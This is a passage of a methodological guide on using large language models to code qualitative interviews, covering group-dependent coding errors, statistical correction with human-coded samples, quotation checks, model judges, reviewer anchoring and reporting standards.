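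Local analysts will sometimes disagree with each other too. In *Navigating Without a Compass*, a study of Chinese medical students that relied on human coding, three researchers worked mainly from the original Chinese. They returned to it for ideas such as hierarchy, silence and authority, which an English translation might distort. When their readings differed, they discussed how each person's background had shaped the coding instead of trying to settle on one correct answer. A team using a model could discuss the model's output in the same way, provided local analysts read the transcripts first and can add meanings missing from that output.

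## Comparing groups with machine-coded interviews

When a model misses a meaning in only one of the groups a study compares, the error can look like a real difference between them. An aid agency may ask whether refugees and their neighbours want different things for their children, and a hospital may ask whether older patients go home with more unanswered questions than younger ones. Researchers with hundreds or thousands of interviews usually answer such questions by counting codes in each group, so it matters which group's interviews the model miscodes as well as how often.

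### Errors that depend on the speaker

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably across texts, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. A comparison between groups is least accurate when the systematic error is larger in one group than in the other.

Suppose the hospital interviews 500 older and 500 younger patients, and 100 of the older ones and 60 of the younger ones went home with questions. A model that misses a fifth of the cases in each group finds 80 and 48. The gap shrinks from 40 to 32, but the model still finds more cases among older patients. Now suppose older patients tend to hint at their questions while younger ones mention them outright. If the model therefore finds half of the older patients' cases and 90% of the younger patients', the counts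 become 50 and 54, and older patients seem slightly better informed. Interviewing ten times as many people would raise the counts to 500 and 540, which would only make the hospital more confident of a false result.

A model's overall accuracy reveals little about this problem. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records, half of them from people taking a new antibiotic, and set the drug's true effect on side effects at 1.0 on the regression's scale. A coder who was wrong at random 15% of the time produced an estimate of 0.62. That is a large error, but a researcher can at least expect random errors like these to pull an estimate towards zero. Another coder was right on 93.6% of records, but missed a quarter of the side effects among people taking the drug and only 1% among the rest. That coder's estimate was 0.37, which made the drug seem much safer than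 it was. A third coder was almost equally accurate, at 93.8%, but missed side effects mainly in the comparison group and so overestimated the effect, at 1.43.

Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight open models. One was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays human raters had scored. The estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention officials alongside good economic news than bad. Labels from two of the eight models supported the opposite conclusion.

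### Refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh

The best-known evidence from interviews comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). It used 2,407 interviews in Cox's Bazar, in which Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshis talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them, using a codebook that drew fine distinctions and was based on a close reading of some of the transcripts. They coded a concrete hope, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, as an ambition, and wanting a child to live with dignity as an aspiration, which could be secular or religious.

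The team gave 19 of the codes to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code. All three models overused most of the codes, as newer models later did with Dutch newspaper articles, and they overused some much more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's. Readers of ChatGPT's results would think religion mattered much less to these parents than the sociologists had found.

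Ashwin and colleagues also found strong evidence that, for many of the codes, the models' errors varied with characteristics of the speaker such as refugee status, gender and education. In the sociologists' coding, low educational ambitions were more common among refugees than among hosts. ChatGPT's coding gave an estimate with the opposite sign, but too close to zero to count as a difference, so a careful researcher would have missed the finding rather than reported its opposite. ChatGPT's coding also showed that parents more often had low educational ambitions when their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

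Ashwin and colleagues instead recommended small classifiers that they had trained on the sociologists' codes. These got 96.9% of decisions right, compared with 90.9% for ChatGPT, and their errors were related to speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes, about as many as expected by chance. The comparison was uneven because the classifiers learned from hundreds of coded interviews, while ChatGPT had four examples per code. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of local human coding than for any particular software.

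Translation may account for some of the pattern. The team worked with machine translations into English, and the Rohingya interviews had already gone through Bengali. The refugees' words were therefore probably translated one more time than their hosts' words, which added a chance for the meaning to change. The study did not separate the effect of translation from the models' own difficulties.

Its figures are out of date, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) added Llama 3, a model from 2024, in the journal version and came to the same overall conclusion. Their advice to train a small model on human codes softened slightly, from "probably preferable" in 2023 to "may be preferable" in 2025. They had also suspected that the problem would persist as models improved. Nobody appears to have tested this by recoding the Cox's Bazar interviews with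 a current model, so the size of the bias today is unknown.

### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. They had 18 models perform 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of tweets, manifesto sentences, news articles, survey answers and similar texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the human labels and again with each model's.

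A model's conclusion counted as wrong if it showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference the human labels showed, or reversed one. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate.

| Human labels show | GPT-4o's labels show | Share of such comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | A difference | 26% |
| A difference | No difference | 32% |
| A difference | The opposite difference | 4% |

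The widely quoted 31% error rate for the strongest models is the average of the rates for the two kinds of comparison, 26% and 36%. Drawing conclusions at random would have given an error rate of about 62%.

This definition makes the models look worse in one respect. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051, the model's conclusion counts as wrong, although the two analyses are practically the same. When the human p-value was just above the 0.05 threshold, the models' rate of false differences approached 70%. Even correct labels lead to wrong conclusions fairly often if there are too few of them. When Baumann and colleagues used 1,000 of the human labels instead of the models', the error rate was still about 20%, so it is fairer to compare the 31% with that figure than with zero.

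However, a model could get the size of a difference badly wrong without counting as mistaken under this definition. GPT-4o's estimate of the size was within 10% of the estimate from human labels for only 2.7% of the differences it correctly found.

High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one essay-labelling task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Researchers can also often get the result they want through their choice of model and prompt. By picking among 18 models and a few prompts for each task, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result could produce a false difference unintentionally.

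### From short texts to interviews

The 31% figure doesn't carry over to interviews. Most of the texts were short, each received a label from a fixed list, and Baumann and colleagues removed items the human coders disagreed on. A qualitative researcher has to keep such passages. Models would probably make more errors on them, but the human coding would also be a less certain standard for judging those errors.

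Even the Bangladeshi interviews were closer to survey answers than to long life stories. They averaged about 13 questions, with answers averaging 14 words. With a two-hour interview, researchers must also decide where to divide the text and how much of the conversation to show the model. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only these two choices moved sentiment labels by 5 to 15 percentage points. If one group tells longer stories than the other, the same rule for dividing transcripts could affect the two groups differently.

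A model's errors probably depend on the speaker here too, because groups of people differ in how they talk. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared models' ratings of interview answers with human ratings and examined 40 of the largest disagreements. In 19 of them, the participant had used language from their own culture or setting without explaining it, such as Marines saying "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Another ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the models rated lower than people did on most measures. In a study comparing Marines with civilians, or talkative patients with quiet ones, such errors could easily be mistaken for findings. Signs of status may have a similar effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige moved a model's labels by 12 to 13 points, which would be a problem for a hospital comparing what surgeons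 and porters say about the same ward.

Error rates do not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared them in three datasets and found that they were mostly similar. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of labels from Black evaluators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. However, these groups were the people judging the texts, so the study shows whose judgements a model matches, not whose speech it misreads.

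Most interview studies are also much smaller than these datasets. With 15 people in each group, researchers seldom run significance tests, but they do write sentences like "this was mainly a concern for the older patients". If six people in each group raised the concern and the model missed it in three of the older patients' interviews, the researchers would report it as mainly a concern for the younger patients. With so few interviews, a person can read them all, so the team doesn't need a statistical remedy.

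### Correcting the counts with a human-coded sample

For larger collections, a team can have people code a random sample and use it to correct the model's totals. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each interview receives a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being sampled

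A label is 1 if the code applies and 0 otherwise. The second term is used only for interviews in the sample, and the others keep the model's label.

Suppose the hospital has 500 interviews from each of two wards and wants to compare how many patients went home with questions. The true number is 100 on each ward, but nobody knows this. The model flags 150 patients on ward A and 100 on ward B. People code a random 100 interviews from each ward, so every interview has a 0.2 chance of being in the sample. This example ignores sampling noise.

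| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 500 | 500 |
| Model's flags, all interviews | 150 | 100 |
| Model's flags, sampled interviews | 30 | 20 |
| Cases people find, sampled interviews | 20 | 20 |
| Correction | (20 − 30) / 0.2 = −50 | (20 − 20) / 0.2 = 0 |
| Corrected total | 100 | 100 |

After the correction, the apparent gap of 50 patients disappears. Without the correction, an ordinary significance test on the model's flags would have given a p-value below 0.001, and the hospital might have investigated what ward A was doing wrong.

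Dividing by 0.2 makes each sampled interview stand for five. If the model flagged a sampled patient and the human coder did not, that interview's corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2, or −4. That value makes no sense for one patient, and corrected values are useful only when added up. They do not show which of the model's other flags are wrong. In Ward B the correction is zero, but the model could still have missed five patients and wrongly flagged five others.

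The human counts alone would have given the same totals here, since 20 cases in a fifth of the interviews scale up to 100 on each ward. The model's labels help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. A random sample of 100 interviews might contain 24 cases instead of 20, and the human counts alone would then give a total of 120. If the model had flagged the four extra patients too, the difference between human and model labels would stay the same, and so would the corrected total.

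The method works however biased the model is, as long as researchers choose the interviews for human coding at random and each interview has a known, nonzero chance of selection. It fails if they pick the interviews that look interesting. The full version replaces the model's raw label with a prediction of the label a human coder would assign, fitted on the human-coded interviews. This makes better use of an inaccurate model and can also account for the speaker's characteristics.

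Egami and colleagues tested the correction on existing datasets with 100 expert labels each. In one, a model classified texts as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy, but its estimate of the prevalence of misinformation was off by nine percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value in 95% of trials, but they did so in 0.6%. The correction removed the bias and raised that figure to 96%. With the correction, the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On several harder tasks, where the model was less accurate, the correction improved very little on the expert labels alone.

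### Fewer false differences, more missed ones

The correction makes the results less certain, because they depend heavily on the sample. If the model and the human coders disagree about 10 of the 100 sampled interviews on each ward, the difference between the corrected totals has a margin of error of nearly 40 patients, so the hospital would usually fail to detect a real gap of 30. An estimate from the human-coded sample alone would have a margin of about 50. If they disagreed about 20 interviews in each 100, the simple correction would give a slightly wider margin than the human-coded sample alone.

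Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off across their 37 tasks. Without correction, model labels produced false positives in 30% to 38% of the comparisons where no real difference existed, even when researchers had replaced some model labels with human ones. Correction lowered this rate to or near the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow, but the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. This increase is partly misleading, because an analysis that reports differences too readily will also catch more of the real ones.

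More surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used a model. Egami and colleagues had found modest gains from combining human labels with a model. However, the studies used different measures, and a small gain in precision may not change many conclusions about statistical significance.

A team that has coded 100 interviews per group by hand should ask whether it needs the model for this comparison before correcting anything. Many teams will have coded such a sample anyway, to check the model's work. The correction is most worth using when there are thousands of interviews, the model agrees closely with the coders, and a false difference would do more harm than a missed one.

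### Errors that people and models share

The correction moves the model's totals towards those that people would have reached with the same codebook, so flaws in the codebook carry over into the corrected figures. Suppose the codebook counts every patient who declines to ask questions as "satisfied with information". The human coders and the model will then both give that label to patients who had questions but held them back. The difference between the human and model labels is zero for these patients, so the correction does not change their results. If older patients hold back more often than younger ones, the hospital will conclude that older patients are better informed, and its confidence intervals will not reflect this error.

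Coders' individual mistakes are easier to deal with than a bad definition. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add another layer of correction. An expert rules on a random portion of the human-coded sample, and those rulings are used to correct the other coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's rulings, provided that the other coders' labels contained some useful information. But Chew and Williams define the right answer as whatever label the expert procedure would assign. Researchers still have to assume that this procedure captures the idea they care about, because the statistics cannot test that.

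The method also needs values it can subtract, and an interpretation does not provide them. A corrected count could show that refugees in Cox's Bazar express low educational ambitions more often than their hosts do, but not whether a parent who hopes for only a few years of school wants little for the child or wants a great deal and has stopped expecting it. Coders could count these two cases separately if the codebook had a code for each, but someone would first have to notice the difference while reading the interviews.

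## Checking the output and dividing the work

Statistical correction can fix errors in a total, but a researcher who quotes patients and interprets what they say also needs to know whether individual codes and quotations are sound. No single check is enough, because one that catches invented quotations will not find a remark that the model missed.

### Seven checks and the fault each catches

| Check | Fault it catches |
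|---|---|
| 1. Code a sample by hand before seeing any output | Misread definitions, overcoding and undercoding |
| 2. Run the model again on the same text | Codes that change from run to run |
| 3. Compare quotations with the transcript | Invented, misattributed or misleading evidence |
| 4. Read a random sample of passages without the code | Omissions |
| 5. Search for cases that contradict each theme | Findings that claim too much |
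| 6. Compare errors between groups of speakers | False or hidden differences between groups |
| 7. Keep a record of prompts and changes | Results that depend on an unreported choice |

Hand coding comes first because it is hard to form an independent reading after seeing someone else's. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two authors wrote codes from 20 survey answers, then separately coded 30 new ones. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.87 for one question and 0.89 for another. With Claude Opus 4.7 as a third coder, alpha fell to 0.82 and 0.84, and the team let the model code the remaining answers. Thirty answers can expose a bad definition of a common code, but a code that applies to 8% of passages would turn up only two or three times. A team that cares about a rare code has to keep adding randomly chosen passages until it has seen a reasonable number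 of cases.

Repeat runs are easy to do, but they test only whether the model codes consistently. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), GPT-5.2 looked for three codes in 23 interviews, twice for each code, and the two runs agreed every time on whether the code was present. This rules out a good deal of random variation, but a model that takes "I said no" at face value will probably do so on every run. Letting the model answer "undecidable" also helps, and Kim and Mitchell recommend using that answer as a warning sign of inaccurate coding.

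To look for omissions, a researcher reads passages to which the model did not apply a given code. Suppose it has left 2,000 passages without the code "holds back questions to spare staff". If she reads 100 of them at random and finds no missed cases, the true rate of omissions could still be about 3%, or 60 passages, because at that rate roughly one sample in 20 would contain no missed cases. Her sample should include passages that carry other codes. The model may have labelled the patient with six people waiting "satisfied with information", and a researcher who read only uncoded passages would miss her.

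Researchers test a theme by looking for contrary cases. If the theme is "patients ration their claims on busy staff", the hospital would look for a patient who asked everything she wanted on a hectic ward, and for one who kept quiet on a slow afternoon. The second would be more interesting, because she might have kept quiet out of embarrassment rather than consideration. A model can suggest candidates quickly, but if it suggests none, the researcher still needs to read some full interviews with patients who don't appear under the theme.

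For the comparison between groups, the team can reuse its hand-coded sample and count how many of the human-coded cases the model found in each group. If the model found nine of ten cases among younger patients and five of ten among older ones, the gap is worrying but could be due to chance, so the next step is to code more interviews by hand.

The table lists the record last, but record-keeping starts with the first prompt. Jeldtoft and Yousef link every code to its interview segment, store a written reason for placing it in a theme, and keep the codes that fitted no theme. The reasons help a reader who wants to dispute a decision, but the model generates them too, and they may not describe how it arrived at the code. The record should include prompts that the team tried and abandoned, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the team kept the prompt with the most convenient result.

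### A quote check on one passage

In another invented discharge interview, a man describes his first night at home.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviewer | How did you manage the first night? |
| 2 | Patient | I didn't know what to do about the dressing. |
| 3 | Interviewer | So nobody explained the dressing? |
| 4 | Patient | Oh, she explained it, the nurse, she was very good. I was still groggy. None of it went in. |

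A model applies the code "staff did not explain wound care" and offers three quotations as evidence, all attributed to the patient.

| Quotation | Wording | Speaker | Context | Supports the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They never told me about the dressing" | Not in the transcript | Nobody | None | No |
| "nobody explained the dressing" | Exact | Interviewer | The patient corrects it in line 4 | No |
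| "I didn't know what to do about the dressing" | Exact | Patient | In line 4 he says the nurse explained it | No |

The last quotation is the dangerous one because the patient said exactly those words, and in a report they would look like good evidence that nobody had explained the dressing. The ward manager might then tell nurses to explain dressings, which they already do. The same words, quoted with line 4, would support the code "could not take in instructions", and the hospital might then telephone patients the next day.

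Software can check a quotation's wording, and also its speaker if the transcript labels each turn. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) describes a desktop program for thematic analysis that discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in its source. In the example, this would remove only the invented quotation. Researchers should keep a list of the discarded quotations so that they can review any code that has lost its evidence.

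The other two tests need a reader. Hill and colleagues had a researcher sort each quotation as a full match, a partial match or no match, and judge whether it supported the code. When a model coded a facilitator's words, they counted that as a separate kind of error. Checking the wording would have caught the false quotations in the Ugandan fistula study, but not the accurate excerpt that stopped just before a woman mentioned suicide. The reader therefore has to read the text before and after each quotation, at least to where the conversation changes subject.

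### Models as judges of interpretation

Since this takes time, some researchers ask one model to grade another's work. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using eight interviews with mathematics teachers. For each of 712 excerpts, five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, then scored all 3,560 sentences for qualities including faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Trained people rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three people rating each one.

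| Model that wrote the sentences | People's average (1 to 5) | Judge's average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 |

The people and the judge put the same two models at the bottom, but the judge ranked the people's favourite third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models. Two random rankings would share the same bottom two one time in ten. Many of Gemini's sentences also broke off in the middle, which explains its low rank and which anyone skimming the output would notice.

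The judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness correlated strongly with people's ratings of coherence (0.90) but only weakly with their ratings of accuracy (0.21). These figures are rough too, but they suggest that a well-formed sentence could score highly whether or not it captured what the speaker meant. The judge's own coherence score was useless for single excerpts because 59 of the 60 received the maximum.

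The largest disagreements on single excerpts are more revealing. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model described her as astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". The reverse happened when a model turned the fragment "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator, which the judge rated 5 and people rated 2.22. A judge that scores this way might mark down "holds back questions to spare staff" and approve "had no questions".

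Han and colleagues recommend using such scores to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. That seems reasonable if someone also reads a few of the rejected outputs. Individual interpretations still need checking, even when they score high. A low score is a reason to look at the passage, since it may indicate either a broken sentence or a good inference. A newer judge may handle implied meaning better, but a team would need to test it against its own readers, preferably several, because the reliability of one person's ratings in this study was about 0.5, compared with at least 0.74 for the average of three.

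### What reviewers do with a model's suggestions

All of this assumes that people will correct a model when it is wrong, but the largest controlled test gives reason to doubt that they will. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about COVID-19 in New York and a codebook of 20 labels. Five people coded each excerpt without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's labels beside the text or already highlighted on the form.

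Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five people applied 40% of the labels it had proposed. When they could see the suggestions, they applied 81% to 87%, and they accepted them at a high rate whether or not the form disclosed that they came from AI. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would have reported. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 excerpts to 19, which moved it from the rarest personal motive to tied for second most common.

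Some of those extra labels may have been right. Coders can easily overlook one of 20 labels, and the experiment had no independent standard for telling a useful reminder from a mistake. But the result undermines any study that measures a model against people who have already seen its answers. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided coders and 0.79 against the aided ones, although its labels were the same. Seeing the model's answers also raises agreement between reviewers, so that agreement isn't independent confirmation either.

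The workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per annotation, compared with 54 seconds without them. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. With the suggestions, the workers reported understanding the task and the community better, but they did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding.

Experts worked faster with GPT-4's suggestions, but the suggestions also influenced them. In Choi, Akter and colleagues' *The LLM Effect* (2024), four policy specialists analysed hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them developed topics unaided and agreed on a list of 27. The other two were given GPT-4's list of 22 and agreed on 12, mostly by grouping or deleting its topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those 20 did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form, including civil society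 advocacy, which the unaided pair had considered important.

The gap between 27 and 12 could partly reflect a difference between the two pairs. The next stage reduced this problem by having each expert code one interview with suggestions and another without. Experts worked through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. They applied 71% of the topics GPT-4 had assigned when they had suggestions, compared with 44% when they didn't. Choi and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

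DeTAILS shows which parts of a model's analysis people leave unchanged. Eighteen qualitative researchers used the tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse 30 Reddit discussions each, on a subject they knew. Sharma and colleagues used F1 scores to compare the model's proposals with what each researcher kept, where 1 means no change. The scores were 0.86 for the concepts that guided the coding, 0.90 for the initial codes, on which participants spent most of their time, and 0.90 for groups of similar codes. The score was 0.97 after the model applied the revised codebook to the remaining discussions. All 18 researchers left the themes unchanged, for a score of 1.00.

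The researchers changed nothing at the stage where several other studies found that models lose the most detail. They may have been satisfied with the themes because they had already corrected the codes, or they may have been tired, since the sessions lasted over two hours. The study had no comparison group who developed themes unaided, so its results don't show whether the researchers accepted the suggested themes because they were good or because seeing them first anchored their judgment.

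The participants took about 33 minutes, which Sharma and colleagues contrast with the seven to eight hours that manual analysis typically takes. Nobody did a manual analysis in this study, and one participant said that for real research she would spend "probably a week" checking the output. The team noticed that people questioned the model's suggestions more than their own assumptions. Questioning the suggestions is useful for catching errors, but reflexivity, as Braun and Clarke use the term, involves researchers questioning their own assumptions.

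Reviewers do sometimes reject a model's codes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three coders welcomed the model's structure at first, then deleted or replaced codes that had lost their context or emotional tone. Whenever a human code and a model code conflicted, they kept the human one. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* worried about agreeing with a code "without being analytical", and one group complained that models produce so many codes that reviewing them becomes a burden.

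The evidence is limited. Both controlled studies used models that are now old. One relied on online workers with no connection to the communities they were reading about, and the other had only four experts. There seems to be no controlled study of experienced qualitative researchers reviewing a 2026 model's codes. Better models could make the problem smaller or harder to see. A team can avoid much of the risk by writing down its own reading of a sample before looking at the model's output.

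### What published studies disclose

Readers can judge these checks only if researchers report them, and many don't. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 journal articles published up to May 2025. Nearly all named a model, and 93% used one of OpenAI's. But 56 reported none of the model's settings, and 34 did not say whether the researchers had used it through a website, through a programming interface or on a local computer. Forty-six included at least part of their prompts, 19 described them in general terms, and 10 gave no details.

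The review's abstract also reports that 97% of the studies had people verify the output. But the matching entry in the results, 73 of 75 studies, is for "human oversight necessity", described as the need for manual review. A study could apparently count just by acknowledging that need. The figure also does not show how much output anyone read or whether they had seen the model's codes first.

The main published guideline is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social science that covers the coding of qualitative data. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in June 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version and date of access, the settings and number of runs, the exact prompts, any human validation and any competing interests. The number of runs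 matters more than it used to, because some newer models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

Feuerriegel and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum standard for reporting, and it does not require any particular validation. A team could complete it honestly even if the only check was one person glancing at the codes. Comparing several models and assessing bias are optional, because neither had the support of two-thirds of the expert panel. But a reader of a study comparing refugees with their hosts would need to know about both.

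*COREQ+LLM*, a more specialised guideline still in development, extends a 2007 checklist for interview and focus group studies. Its developers have consulted 141 experts, and its planned sections include the researchers' own role, how they refined their prompts, and how they validated the output. The project's summary still describes it as "emerging", and no final version seems to have appeared. Kempny and colleagues, who are among its developers, argue that it is urgently needed but acknowledge a common criticism of the original checklist, that researchers can tick its boxes without thinking about their methods. Many journals already ask for a general declaration of AI use, but readers would not learn from it how anyone checked the codes.

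### Three ways to divide the work

Teams have divided the work in three main ways. In a model-first arrangement, the model codes everything and people correct its coding. In a human-first one, people code a sample and settle the codebook before the model codes the rest. With a model as second reader, people code all the material, then compare their coding with the model's.

No study seems to have timed all three on the same interviews. The table below uses the experts' speeds from Choi and colleagues to estimate the time for 50 interviews of 10,000 words each, with one person coding.

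| | Model first | Human first | Model as second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | Speed | An independent test of the model's coding | A second opinion that cannot shape the first reading |
| Main risk | Reviewers accept plausible codes and overlook omissions | Ideas missing from the sample never enter the codebook | Researchers dismiss every difference |
| Coding or reviewing | 37 hours | 17 hours for ten interviews | 86 hours |
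| Further checking | Omissions and contrary cases | All seven checks on the other 40 interviews | Passages on which the person and the model differ |

The estimates are rough because they come from four people assigning 20 topics to paragraphs, and a team with a subtler codebook may work at a different speed. The work in the last row could also take a long time. If the person and the model differed on 300 passages and each disagreement took two minutes, the second-reader arrangement would need another ten hours.

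Studies in which a model codes first can be careful. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how software developers discuss AI, the authors wrote the codes and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them to 15 documents. One author then checked every label over four rounds and changed 234. This is much more thorough than checking the usual sample, and the number of changes shows that the labels needed it. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) used two Claude models as coders and had two authors separately review the result. If both authors chose the same alternative to a label, it replaced the original, and a person settled the other disagreements. Having two reviewers reduces carelessness, but both started from the same suggestion and could have been anchored by it.

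*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows how a second reader can help find problems with code definitions. The team first tried to develop codes with a model, but the codes became broad and repetitive as the material grew. One person then coded the whole dataset, the model coded it separately, and a second person coded a tenth of it. On that tenth, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model. The model applied codes more freely, but nine of the ten most common values were the same. The two people differed mainly over a few codes, including "Helpful" and "Customisation", and the team concluded that it should have discussed their definitions more. A model's coding can also help researchers find such problems, provided they don't use it to settle disagreements.

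Having people code first is usually best for a count across hundreds of interviews, because the team can also use the hand-coded sample for statistical correction if it selects the sample at random. Using the model as a second reader suits a smaller interpretive study in which the researcher plans to read everything anyway. Having the model code first is easiest to justify when the codes are plain or when nobody would otherwise read the material.

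A project can also mix these arrangements. After their blind comparison of codes on teachers' messages, Liu and colleagues judged six codes suitable for automation, four fully and two with light review. They recommended human oversight for any code that depends on context. The hospital could let a model find every mention of a leaflet, have a person check a sample of those, and leave "holds back questions to spare staff" to someone who has read the whole interview.
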